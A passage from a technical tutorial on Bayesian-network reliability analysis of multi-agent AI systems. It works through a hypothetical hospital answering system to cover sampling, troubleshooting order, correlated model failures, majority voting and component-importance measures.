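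The harder version of the explanation problem is to find the most probable combination of states for a few chosen variables, summing over the rest. Kwisthout (2015) describes one case where this is feasible, in which treewidth is small, each variable has few states and the best combination has a high probability. The hospital network has small treewidth and few states per variable, but its best combination does not have a high probability. The problem is still feasible there because the network has only seven variables.

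Two free Python libraries, pyAgrum and pgmpy, can each do these calculations exactly or by sampling. The user enters the arrows and tables, then asks for the probability of any variable given the evidence. A team can check that it entered its tables correctly by calculating a few probabilities by hand, as above, and comparing them with the library's results.

### Sampling when failures are rare

When a network is too densely connected for exact inference, a computer can simulate it instead. Forward sampling repeatedly draws a value for each variable, following the order of the arrows and using the probability tables, and counts how often a failure occurs. Bibartiu and colleagues used this method for services with up to 300 copies. Where they could also calculate the exact answer, they found no significant difference between it and the sampled results over 40 repetitions.

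Forward sampling wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. Only 2.9% of simulated hospital runs release a wrong answer. We need about 3,350 runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. We would need about 100 million if only one run in a million released a wrong answer. Diagnosis has the same problem, because it can use only the simulated runs that match the evidence.

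Importance sampling draws the cases of interest more often and corrects for this with weights. The simplest version, likelihood weighting, draws D, S, R and M as usual but sets G and K to 1 in every run. Each run gets the weight P(G=1 | R, M) · P(K=1 | S), and the average weight estimates P(Y=1). A run with a familiar question and no failures upstream has a weight of 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, while one with an unusual question and failed retrieval has a weight of 0.709 × 0.5 = 0.355. This reduces the number of runs needed from 3,350 to about 680.

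We can go further by making half of the questions unusual instead of a tenth. To correct for this, we multiply the weight of each run by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if its question is unusual and by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if it is familiar. About 250 runs are then enough.

Making the wrong events more common can increase the number of runs needed. If we drew D and S as 1 with probability 0.5 but left G and K at their original probabilities, we would need about 4,000 runs, more than with plain forward sampling. About 29% of wrong answers occur with a sound store and a familiar question, and this scheme simulates that case less often and gives each such failure a large weight.

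Sampling is not guaranteed to be fast either. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that even approximate inference is NP-hard in the worst case, although some distributions that are hard to calculate are easy to sample from.

### The error from passing on one number

Many tools for AI agents avoid the cost of exact inference by giving each component one risk number and treating its parents as independent. In the hospital system, this shortcut gives the right values for retrieval (0.0779), routing (0.0298) and the checker (0.23). It then combines the first two with the noisy-OR formula:

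P(G=1) ≈ 1 − 0.97 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.0779) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.0298) = 0.0966

P(Y=1) ≈ 0.0966 × 0.23 = 0.0222

The correct values are 0.0948 for the draft and 0.0290 for the released answer. The estimate for the draft is slightly too high because retrieval and routing tend to fail in the same runs, so fewer runs have at least one failure. The estimate for the released answer is 23% too low because multiplying two averages ignores that input shift makes wrong drafts more common in the runs where the checker is weakest. A hospital that accepted at most 2.5% wrong answers would mistakenly approve the system based on this estimate.

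We can fix this by using the shortcut once for familiar questions and once for unusual ones, then averaging the results, because the failures of retrieval, routing and the checker are independent for a given value of S. This gives exactly 0.0290. Each additional common cause with two values doubles the number of calculations, so the method suits systems with a few known common causes.

Liu and colleagues' PropUQ-MAS uses the shortcut because the joint probabilities of the agents' errors are not available while a system is running. Its calculation time grows in proportion to the number of agents and messages. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption can fail. For example, a malicious instruction in the text can act as a common cause, as input shift does, by making an agent both more error-prone and more willing to accept others' errors.

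Loops in a conversation add another error. Suppose two agents read each other's messages, each makes its own mistake with probability 0.1, and each adopts the other's mistakes with probability 0.5. Each agent is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The repeated noisy-OR updates in HalluProp, the method by Lin and colleagues, give 0.174 after three rounds and eventually 0.182, because they count part of each agent's own risk again when it returns through the other agent. HalluProp learns its probabilities by fitting the output of this formula, so training may partly compensate.

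The interaction-effect model of Ganguly and colleagues averages log-odds, which introduces an error even with a single sender. In the earlier example, where a receiver rejected the answer of a sender with a risk of 0.3, the model gave the receiver a risk of 0.49. The exact calculation averages the receiver's risk when the sender is correct (0.731) and when it is wrong (0.076), which gives 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.076 = 0.53. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the error is at most the variance of the log-odds divided by 12√3, a bound of 0.12 in this case. They also point out that the exact calculation would have taken little computation in their experiments, because no agent in the chain or the fully connected group had more than three senders, and three senders have only eight joint states.

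These errors matter less if a team only wants to rank answers by risk. In Ganguly and colleagues' chains of agents, carrying risk forward from earlier steps, rather than using only the sender's own uncertainty, raised the average AUROC for the final answer from 0.631 to 0.655. But a team that needs an actual failure rate should do the exact calculation, at least for the common causes it knows about.

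### What to inspect or repair next

The most probable cause is not always the best place to start, because some checks take much longer than others. Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse (1994), in *Troubleshooting under Uncertainty*, looked for the sequence of checks and repairs with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that one of two components is faulty, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that repairing them costs C₁ and C₂. Starting with the first costs C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂ on average, and starting with the second costs C₂ + (1 − p₂)C₁. The first order is cheaper when

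p₁ / C₁ > p₂ / C₂.

The same rule gives the best order for any number of components under three conditions: exactly one component is faulty, the costs don't depend on the order, and the team observes only whether the system works between repairs. If the team can inspect a component before repairing it, the inspection cost replaces C. The repair cost drops out because the team pays it only for the faulty component.

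Suppose the hospital's log shows that retrieval failed but does not record D or S. Checking the revision dates in the document store takes 10 minutes, while a doctor needs 60 minutes to determine whether the question was of an unfamiliar kind. Dividing each cause's probability by the minutes needed to check it gives 0.280/10 = 0.028 for the store and 0.662/60 = 0.011 for the question. The team should therefore check the store first, even though input shift is more than twice as likely.

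The rule's assumption of a single fault does not quite hold here, since both causes are present in 7% of such runs and neither in 13%. We can therefore check the answer by calculating the expected time until the team has found a cause or ruled out both:

store first: 10 + 0.720 × 60 = 53.2 minutes

question first: 60 + 0.338 × 10 = 63.4 minutes

Checking the store first remains the better choice as long as it takes less than about 25 minutes.

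Some observations are useful only because they help the team decide what to check first. For example, the team could look up whether routing failed too, which happens in 16% of these runs. If it did, the probability of input shift rises to 0.975, and checking the question first saves about 2.5 minutes on average. If it did not, it is still better to check the store first. The lookup therefore saves 0.16 × 2.5 = 0.4 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if a script does it instantly but not if it takes an engineer two minutes.

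Comparing every possible plan soon becomes impractical as the number of components grows. Heckerman and colleagues calculated that five components and three observations produce nearly 340,000 endpoints. Their method looks only one observation ahead. It compares the cost of starting repairs now with the cost of making one observation first, takes the best next step, and recalculates.

*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, a 1990s paper (Breese and Heckerman, 2013), applied this to printing problems in Windows 95 and added tests that temporarily change the system's settings. In one example, repairing parts in the best order would take 13.62 minutes on average. Printing to a local printer first would show whether the fault lies in the computer or the network, which would reduce the average to 12.98 minutes, including 2 minutes to change the settings and change them back. In simulations, such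 tests reduced the average repair time from 14.4 to 13.4 minutes. For the hospital, a similar test would be to run the failed question on an up-to-date copy of the document store.

Repairs can also fail. Langseth and Jensen (2003) designed the method in *Decision theoretic troubleshooting of coherent systems* for printer owners who might install a part incorrectly without noticing. They multiply the probability that a component caused the failure by the probability that the repair works. If refreshing the store removes the old guideline from the search index only 80% of the time, the chance that a refresh fixes the data fault behind a failed retrieval falls from 0.280 to 0.224.

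After a repair, the team must discard earlier observations of anything the repair could have changed. Once the team has replaced the guideline, the old record of failed retrieval no longer describes the system. The team should rerun the question and check the returned pages as well as the final answer, since the model can draft a correct answer even when retrieval fails.

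## Measuring how far a failure spreads

We can also use the hospital's network to predict how much damage a fault would do. We set the fault to 1, compute the failure probabilities downstream, then set it to 0 and compute them again. The difference is the effect of the fault. We need the second calculation because some of those failures would have happened anyway.

### Counting the extra failures

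Take a data fault (D). Averaged over familiar and unusual questions, the probability that retrieval fails is

with the fault: 0.9 × 0.608 + 0.1 × 0.7256 = 0.620

without it: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.314 = 0.049.

The fault therefore adds 0.570 retrieval failures per run. It adds no routing failures, because no path leads from D to M. With the fault, as we calculated earlier, the draft is wrong with probability 0.4456 for familiar questions and 0.5723 for unusual ones. Without it, these probabilities are 0.0484 and 0.3219. The extra wrong drafts are

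(0.9 × 0.4456 + 0.1 × 0.5723) − (0.9 × 0.0484 + 0.1 × 0.3219) = 0.383.

For the released answer, we also multiply each term by the probability that the checker misses the error:

(0.9 × 0.4456 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5723 × 0.5) − (0.9 × 0.0484 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3219 × 0.5) = 0.084.

Adding these up gives 0.570 + 0 + 0.383 + 0.084 = 1.04 extra failed variables. The same calculation for input shift (S), averaging over D, gives 0.90.

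| Variable | Data fault | No data fault | Difference | Input shift | No input shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval fails (R) | 0.620 | 0.049 | 0.570 | 0.335 | 0.049 | 0.285 |
| Routing fails (M) | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.010 | 0.198 |
| Draft wrong (G) | 0.458 | 0.076 | 0.383 | 0.334 | 0.068 | 0.266 |
| Wrong answer released (Y) | 0.109 | 0.025 | 0.084 | 0.167 | 0.014 | 0.154 |
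| Total | 1.217 | 0.180 | 1.04 | 1.044 | 0.141 | 0.90 |

A data fault causes more failures inside the system, but input shift causes almost twice as many wrong answers. The total also depends on which variables we count. We left out the checker (K) because a weak checker does no harm when the draft is correct. Including it would add 0.30 to the total for input shift, raising it to 1.20, which is above the total for a data fault. Splitting retrieval into two variables would raise both totals without changing the system. A team should therefore choose the list of variables before it compares faults, and report the effect on the released answer separately.

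D and S have no parents, so setting them gives the same probabilities as observing them. For retrieval, the probabilities differ. Of the logged runs with failed retrieval, 24.0% release a wrong answer, but the figure would be only 16.5% if a tester made retrieval fail in randomly chosen runs.

A team can estimate these totals from a log, without the network's tables. In a log of 1,000 runs, about 50 have a data fault. Comparing those runs with the rest estimates the 1.04 with a standard error of about 0.15, provided the 50 runs come from separate incidents.

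### The size of a cascade

An average of about one extra failure could mean one in every run, or several in some runs and none in others. The table shows how many of R, M, G and Y fail.

| Condition | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data fault | 90.0% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Data fault | 36.0% | 18.8% | 33.6% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| No input shift | 91.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
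| Input shift | 51.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.9% | 3.0% |

A data fault is harmless in about a third of runs. When it spreads, it usually causes failed retrieval and a wrong draft that the checker catches. Input shift is harmless more often, but it makes three or more variables fail in 19% of runs, compared with 12% for a data fault, because it weakens the checker as well as the components before it.

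Published counts often cover only failed runs. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) divides the work of a multi-agent system into four stages and reports that at least two stages failed in 67% of failed runs. All four failed in 22% and none failed in 13%, so the four stages do not account for every failure. These figures show how often stages fail together, but not whether one failure caused another.

### The share carried by each path

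A data fault can reach the released answer by only one path, D → R → G → Y, while input shift can reach it by three. To measure the effect of one of these three paths, we let a single component respond as if the question were unusual while the others respond as if it were familiar. If only retrieval responds as if the question were unusual, the draft is wrong with probability 0.261, and the probability of a wrong answer is 0.261 × 0.2 = 0.052. Without input shift, the probability of a wrong answer is 0.014, so this path adds 0.039.

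We can also start with full input shift and block one path by making retrieval behave as it does for familiar questions. The probability of a wrong answer then falls from 0.167 to 0.080, a drop of 0.087.

| Path | Added by this path alone | Removed by blocking it | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through retrieval | 0.039 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| Through routing | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
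| Through the checker | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| Sum | 0.078 | 0.224 | 0.154 |

The effects of the three paths, each taken alone, add up to only half of the total effect of 0.154. The other half arises because input shift produces more wrong drafts and makes the checker miss more of them in the same runs. To divide the whole effect among the paths, we can switch them on one after another in each of the six possible orders and average what each path adds. The last column shows the resulting shares, which are 41% for retrieval, 19% for routing and 40% for the checker. A team deciding what to protect should use the middle column, which shows the benefit of making one component immune to input shift.

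### Why the product rule fails

The usual way to estimate the probability that components fail together is to multiply their separate failure probabilities, which is correct only if they fail independently. For two components, the size of the error is exactly the size of the covariance between their failure indicators (1 if a component fails, 0 if it doesn't).

Let F₁ and F₂ be 1 when the components fail and 0 when they work, with failure probabilities q₁ and q₂. The covariance is the average of F₁F₂ minus the product of the two averages. Since F₁F₂ is 1 only when both components fail,

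P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + Cov(F₁, F₂).

The probability that both work is 1 − q₁ − q₂ + P(both fail), so

P(both work) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + Cov(F₁, F₂).

If two components' failures have a positive covariance, the components are more likely to both fail, and more likely to both work, than the product rule predicts. The rule therefore underestimates the risk of system failure when the components are redundant, meaning that the system fails only if both fail. It overestimates that risk when the system needs both components to work.

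When a single common cause explains the dependence, the covariance is easy to calculate. If S raises the two failure probabilities by a₁ and a₂, and nothing else connects the components, then

Cov(F₁, F₂) = P(S=1) · P(S=0) · a₁ · a₂.

The draft and the checker are a redundant pair. Input shift raises their failure probabilities by 0.266 and 0.3, so the covariance of their failures is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.266 × 0.3 = 0.0072. The product rule gives 0.0948 × 0.23 = 0.0218 for the probability that both fail, and adding the covariance gives the correct value, 0.0290. Retrieval and routing must both work for the model to get the right pages and the right tools. The product rule gives a probability of 89.5% that both work, and the correct value is 90.0%.

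The formula also suggests that redundancy would work better if the hospital found a checker that did better on unusual questions than on familiar ones. Then a₂ would be negative, and errors would get through less often than the product rule predicts.

### How often models fail together

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how much a shared model matters, using 18,000 retail and finance tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. One agent passed its work to another, and a program scored both. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B. The second used the same model, a smaller one from the same company (Ministral 8B) or one from Google (Gemma 3 12B), with 6,000 tasks for each.

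| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Product rule | Both fail, when at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different model and company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

The first row shows that covariance raises the rates of both joint failure and joint success. If one correct agent had been enough, the pair would have failed in 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% predicted by the product rule. But both agents had to succeed, and they did so in 59.7% of cases, compared with a predicted 38.1%.

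Part of the 90% may come from the handover, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's work harder. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents that worked separately. In one of these tests, two agents using the same model both failed in 83% of the tasks where at least one failed. When one of the agents used a different model, this fell to 62–64%. These lower figures are the better guide for a checker that never sees how the draft was produced.

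Changing the company as well made no consistent difference. The apparently higher overlap between companies than within one is misleading, because Ministral 8B failed much more often than its partner, so many of its failures had to occur alone. Even if every failure of its partner had coincided with one of its own, the overlap would have been only 39.3/50.8 = 77%.

The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in failure rates. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 780 for the same model, 130 for a different model from the same company and 110 for the Google model. The experiment tested only one substitute of each kind, so it cannot show whether buying from several companies helps in general. The substitutes also differed from the original in ability, so different weaknesses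 may not explain all of the benefit.

An odds ratio above 100 between different models is still very large. Some tasks are probably hard for any model. All the agents also had to answer within 160 tokens (roughly 120 words), which could have made them fail on the same tasks. In a Bayesian network, task difficulty would be a common cause of both failures, like input shift in the hospital, and replacing one model would not remove it.

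The 90% figure should not be copied directly into another system's conditional probability tables. When Grok 4.5 took the first position, it failed in 1.7% of 1,901 tasks and the second agent failed in 5.9%. The second agent failed in all 33 tasks where Grok had failed, but it also failed in tasks where Grok had succeeded, so both failed in only 29% of the tasks where at least one did. A team should measure this overlap on its own tasks, with the models it plans to use.

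### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Without data on joint failures, the possible range can be very wide. If the hospital's team knew only that 9.5% of drafts are wrong and that the checker would miss 23% of errors, the rate of released wrong answers could be anything from 0 to 9.5%. For m components that must all work, with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ of doing so, the lowest possible probability of success is

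max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)).

For four components that each work 75% of the time, this is zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by also measuring how often pairs and triples of components work in the same task. They then calculate the lowest probability that everything works under any joint distribution that agrees with these measurements, within their margins of error. For m components, this is a linear program with 2ᵐ unknowns, which is easy to solve for four components but impractical for fifty.

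A test of the linear program used four agents running the same model on 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53% of them. Using only the success rates of single agents and pairs, the guaranteed minimum for all four succeeding was 25%. Adding the rates for triples raised it to 41%. Because all four agents ran on the same tasks, the 53% also gives a 95% lower confidence limit directly, at about 50%. The linear program is useful when a team has tested groups of components together but has not run the complete system.

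Fitting a model of how the components depend on each other gives a narrower estimate, but it can be wrong. Suppose three components each work 60% of the time and each pair works together 46.5% of the time. A standard model with one hidden common factor then implies that all three work in 39% of runs, but a different distribution with the same single and pair rates gives 33%. When Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated data from this second distribution, the fitted model's 95% lower limit was below the true value in 36% of simulations with 250 runs and in 1% of those with 2,000. More data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. A Bayesian network that omits a common cause can go wrong in the same way.

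Real models also all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A one-factor statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen is a small count, but the 90% interval for the ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate, 1.7 to 3.4, excludes 1. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or otherwise, cannot be right on questions that all of them get wrong.

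### Three models and a voter

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network to compare the reliability of a majority vote with that of the best single model. The paper's system reads images of a web page from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the official hazard statements for a substance. Three models read the page separately, and a voter keeps each statement that at least two of them report.

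The network includes a shared cause through the beta-factor method, which reliability engineers use for redundant equipment. Let q be a model's failure probability, q_min that of the best model, and γ the fraction of q_min that comes from a cause shared by all three. The shared cause occurs with probability c, and each model has a remaining, independent failure probability q′:

c = γ · q_min and q′ = (q − c) / (1 − c).

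If Q is the probability that at least two of the independent failures occur, and v the probability that the voter itself fails, then

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) · [c + (1 − c) · Q].

In the earlier example of three models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a perfect voter, the voted answer is wrong 2.8% of the time when γ = 0, 5.8% when γ = 0.5, and 10% when γ = 1. The results for γ = 0 and γ = 1 match the earlier ones.

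A vote can fail more often than the best model alone if that model is much better than the others. With failure rates of 2%, 10% and 43% and no shared cause, the vote fails in 5.2% of cases, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the best one. If the voter itself also fails 5% of the time, the system fails in 9.9% of cases, about as often as the middle model.

The models in the experiment were about this unequal. Each read the pages of nine substances ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons.

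| System | Wrong results | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated by the network | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its actual results | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote was much better than the two weaker models, but the results give no reason to prefer it to GPT-5-mini. Voting could still help a team that did not know in advance which model was best, because it protects against choosing a bad one. The one wrong vote came after a Gemini call failed. With only two models left, a single omission was enough to lose a hazard statement, and the network did not include this situation.

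The estimated ranges reflect different prior assumptions but not the uncertainty from having only nine substances. Ten readings of the same page are far from independent, and all of Gemini's errors came from one substance. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of calls, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped widely.

The experiment also provides little evidence about shared causes. Changing γ from 0 to 1 raised the upper estimate for the vote only from 6.2% to 7.2%, but γ is a fraction of the best model's failure rate, which was close to zero. The formula has no term for a cause that affects only the two weaker models, although this is the combination most likely to make the vote fail. Those two models never failed on the same page reading in the data, but with errors on one and three of seven substances, they would have no failures in common by chance more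 than half the time.

### When errors fade between agents

In the hospital, a data fault has less effect at each later stage, adding 0.57 retrieval failures, 0.38 wrong drafts and 0.08 wrong answers. Other researchers describe the same process without a Bayesian network by following the size of an error or the spread of a false claim.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, run each question twice, once normally and once with an error added. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, with separate scores for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance. Their method, REPA, then fits two matrices for each agent. One describes how incoming messages change the agent's input, and the other how its input changes its output. Multiplying the matrices along a path gives the effect of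 that path, and adding all the paths gives the total:

x = (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) · M · B · z

Here z is the original error, B describes where it enters, M describes how each agent responds, and W describes how a change in one agent's output affects the next agent's output. The term Wᵏ covers all paths with k handovers, and L is the length of the longest path. If one agent passes on 80% of a change and the next passes on 50% of what it receives, 40% of the original change remains.

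REPA adds up the effects of the paths, so it could not represent the combined effect of wrong drafts and a weak checker, which causes half of the damage from input shift in the hospital. It still ranked experimental conditions well by how strongly they responded to errors. Across six agent layouts and three Qwen models, its rank correlation with the measured responses was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a regression that ignored the steps in between. The sizes of the responses were harder to predict. The average error was 0.22–0.24 for REPA and 0.25–0.26 for the regression. REPA's scores describe changes in text, so they cannot serve as failure probabilities.

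In the same experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when all agents received the error in their shared input, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. In the single-agent case, the other agents usually prevented the error from changing the final answer. An error in the shared input is a common cause of the agents' mistakes, and no agent has a clean copy to compare it with.

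Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, also report that errors fade. They had two or three models rewrite an answer in turn, in 500 runs on ten topics, and scored the unsupported claims in each version from 0 to 1. They describe the score h after each step as

hᵢ = α · hᵢ₋₁ + b + noise,

where b represents errors that arise because the question itself is unclear. If α is between −1 and 1, the score settles at b / (1 − α) on average. With α = 0.6 and b = 0.1, for example, it would settle at 0.25, so even a chain that reduces errors need not remove them. The study leaves estimating α to future work.

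With three models, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. However, the averages by model and by position show that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third, so part of the drop may only reflect differences between the models. When a further test changed the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 in last place, compared with 0.42 in first, which suggests that some of the improvement was real. Llama in last place gave the lowest scores, 0.26 to 0.27.

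Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, despite the lower score. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one version to the next, 35% were corrected, 19% were weakened, 21% remained errors and 7% got worse. Another 11% disappeared, and 4% were correct until the next model spoiled or removed them. A team should therefore check what a chain of agents leaves out as well as what it gets wrong.

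Errors can also grow, especially when agents keep reading each other's messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like the spread of a disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a false claim in round t, β the probability that a message passes the claim on, and δ the probability that an agent drops it:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

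The product covers all agents j whose messages agent i reads. The expression in square brackets is a noisy-OR without a leak, and like PropUQ-MAS it treats the senders as independent. While few agents believe the claim, it spreads if

β · ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. In a group where everyone reads everyone else, ρ(A) is the number of agents minus one. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, a false claim would die out in a group of five (0.20 < 0.30) but spread in a group of nine (0.40 > 0.30).

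In the experiments, agents almost never dropped a planted claim. The fitted δ was at most 0.025 in all four layouts, while β ranged from 0.37 in a decentralised group to 0.92 in a chain. By the end, 82% to 100% of the agents relied on the claim. This is much worse than in the REPA experiments with a single affected agent, but Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on the claim, whereas the REPA figures measure the accuracy of the final answer.

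The growth condition does not work for a system without loops. ρ(A) is always zero in such a system, so the condition implies that every error fades, even though an error can travel the full length of a chain. For the hospital system, the extra failures at each step are a better measure.

A simpler description uses only λ, the average number of new items that each item produces. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applies it to claims in agent discussions, whether true or false. If λ is below 1, a cascade stays small, averaging 1 / (1 − λ) items in total, or 2 for λ = 0.5 and 10 for λ = 0.9. If λ is above 1, the cascade grows until the system runs out of agents, context or steps. When λ is close to 1, sizes vary so widely that the average is a poor predictor of the next cascade's size, and the whole distribution is more useful.

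## Finding the components that matter most

The most critical component may be the one that does the most damage when it fails, the one most worth fixing, or the one most worth monitoring. Each of these has its own measure, and they can be different components. The measures below concern the rate of wrong answers that reach a doctor. They do not count the other failures a fault causes or show what an engineer should inspect after a particular failure.

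### How much damage a failure does

Birnbaum importance, which dates from the late 1960s, is the rate at which the system's failure probability changes as one component's failure probability changes. If components fail independently, it equals the system's failure probability when the component has failed minus the system's failure probability when the component works. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, warns that the original definition does not apply when failures depend on each other, for example through a common cause.

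A causal network avoids this problem if we set the component's state instead of observing it. The result is the average causal effect:

effect of X = P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 | do(X=0))

If retrieval always failed, 16.5% of answers would be wrong when they reached the doctor, compared with 1.3% if it never failed, so the effect of retrieval is 0.152. We already have the effects of input shift (0.154) and a data fault (0.084), and the same calculation gives 0.103 for routing.

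### How much a repair would help

Risk reduction worth divides the current failure probability by the probability that remains when the component works. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, distinguish two versions:

observed: P(Y=1) / P(Y=1 | X=0)

interventional: P(Y=1) / P(Y=1 | do(X=0))

A repair is an intervention, so the second version is the right one for choosing repairs. A worth of 2 means a perfect repair would halve the rate of wrong answers.

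| Variable | Effect of a failure | Interventional worth | Wrong answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift (S) | 0.154 | 2.13 | 53% |
| Retrieval (R) | 0.152 | 2.26 | 56% |
| Routing (M) | 0.103 | 1.19 | 16% |
| Data fault (D) | 0.084 | 1.17 | 14% |

Input shift has a slightly larger effect than retrieval failure, but fixing retrieval has a larger benefit. The two rankings can differ because the benefit depends on how often a component fails, while the effect only compares a component that always fails with one that never does. For a variable without parents, the benefit is the effect times the failure probability, so removing input shift would prevent 0.154 × 0.10 = 0.0154 wrong answers per run.

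Frequency alone does not explain why retrieval comes first, since retrieval fails in only 7.8% of runs. What matters is when it fails. About 43% of retrieval failures occur on unusual questions, where the checker misses half of all errors. On those questions, a retrieval failure raises the probability of a wrong answer by 0.304, compared with 0.135 on familiar ones. The benefit of perfect retrieval is therefore

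0.0445 × 0.135 + 0.0335 × 0.304 = 0.0162,

where 0.0445 and 0.0335 are the probabilities of a retrieval failure on a familiar and on an unusual question. Multiplying the average effect by the average failure rate would give only 0.0119.

The observed worth of retrieval is 2.59, which overstates the gain from repairing it. Runs in which retrieval worked had fewer unusual questions (7.2% instead of 10%), so routing and the checker also did better in them. Repairing retrieval would not change the mix of questions. The observed worth of routing is also too high, at 1.31 instead of 1.19. The two versions agree for D and S.

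### Sharing out the blame

A component's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of system failures in which it was part of a minimal cut set, a combination containing only the failures needed to bring the system down. In the hospital, one such combination is a retrieval failure that spoils the draft and a checker that misses the error, which occurs in 62% of released wrong answers. Perfect retrieval would prevent only 56% of released wrong answers, because in the other 6% something else also spoiled the draft.

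Shapley shares divide responsibility for released errors among the components so that the shares add up to 100%. Each share is the component's average contribution over every order in which we could fix the components, as we did for the paths from input shift. A perfect drafting model would prevent every released error, and so would a perfect checker. Adding their separate effects gives 200%, whereas their Shapley shares are 50% each.

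Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies this to the steps of a single failed agent run. One test used a simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong, which each does with probability 0.3 when repeated. Repeating both steps would prevent the failure with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Repeating one while keeping the other's error would prevent it with probability 0.7, so adding the two single effects gives 1.4, which is more than the effect of repeating both. The exact Shapley shares are 0.455 each, and Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45. These shares are useful for describing responsibility but do not predict the effect of a repair, since repairing one step here would prevent the failure with a probability well above 0.455.

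### The checker, and what a team can really achieve

The checker (K) has an effect of 0.095, less than that of routing, but a perfect checker would prevent every released error, so its risk reduction worth is infinite. The same is true of the draft. Rausand shows that this is always true of redundant components, because a system that fails only when both parts fail cannot fail if either is perfect.

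Nobody can build a perfect checker, so a better comparison uses improvements the team could actually make. Rausand calls this the credible improvement potential. Suppose the team has four options, each of which halves one kind of failure:

| Option | Engineering time | Wrong answers prevented per 1,000 | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve data faults | 1 week | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Halve retrieval failures | 4 weeks | 8.1 | 2.0 |
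| Halve the checker's misses | 8 weeks | 14.5 | 1.8 |
| Halve routing failures | 2 weeks | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Working on the checker gives the largest gain, but working on data faults gives the most gain for the time spent, even though data faults ranked last on every measure so far.

Input shift is missing from the table because the hospital cannot choose what doctors ask. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) looks for variables that have a large causal effect and are under the designer's control. The designer cannot change the weather that makes roads slippery, but can rule out self-driving in heavy rain below freezing. The hospital could likewise refuse unusual questions or send them to a person.

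A team should test a proposed repair before adopting it. One way is to swap a single model in the live system and compare results. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) reports that this greatly sped up the engineers' improvements. Testing the whole system matters because improving one model can make the system worse, even after retraining the models downstream, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* with a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians.

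A component may still matter even if replacing it with a perfect version makes no difference. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, studied a simulated investment agent that detects the state of the market, generates scenarios, then chooses a portfolio. Giving the agent perfect knowledge of the market changed its risk-adjusted return by only 0.04 (± 0.15). But the scenario generator preserved only 29% of the difference in average returns between good markets and crises, so it could have hidden the benefit of better detection. Alzahrani records such results as "unresolved". The agent contains no language model, but a drafting model that did not use the retrieved pages would hide the benefit of better retrieval in the same way.

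### What to monitor

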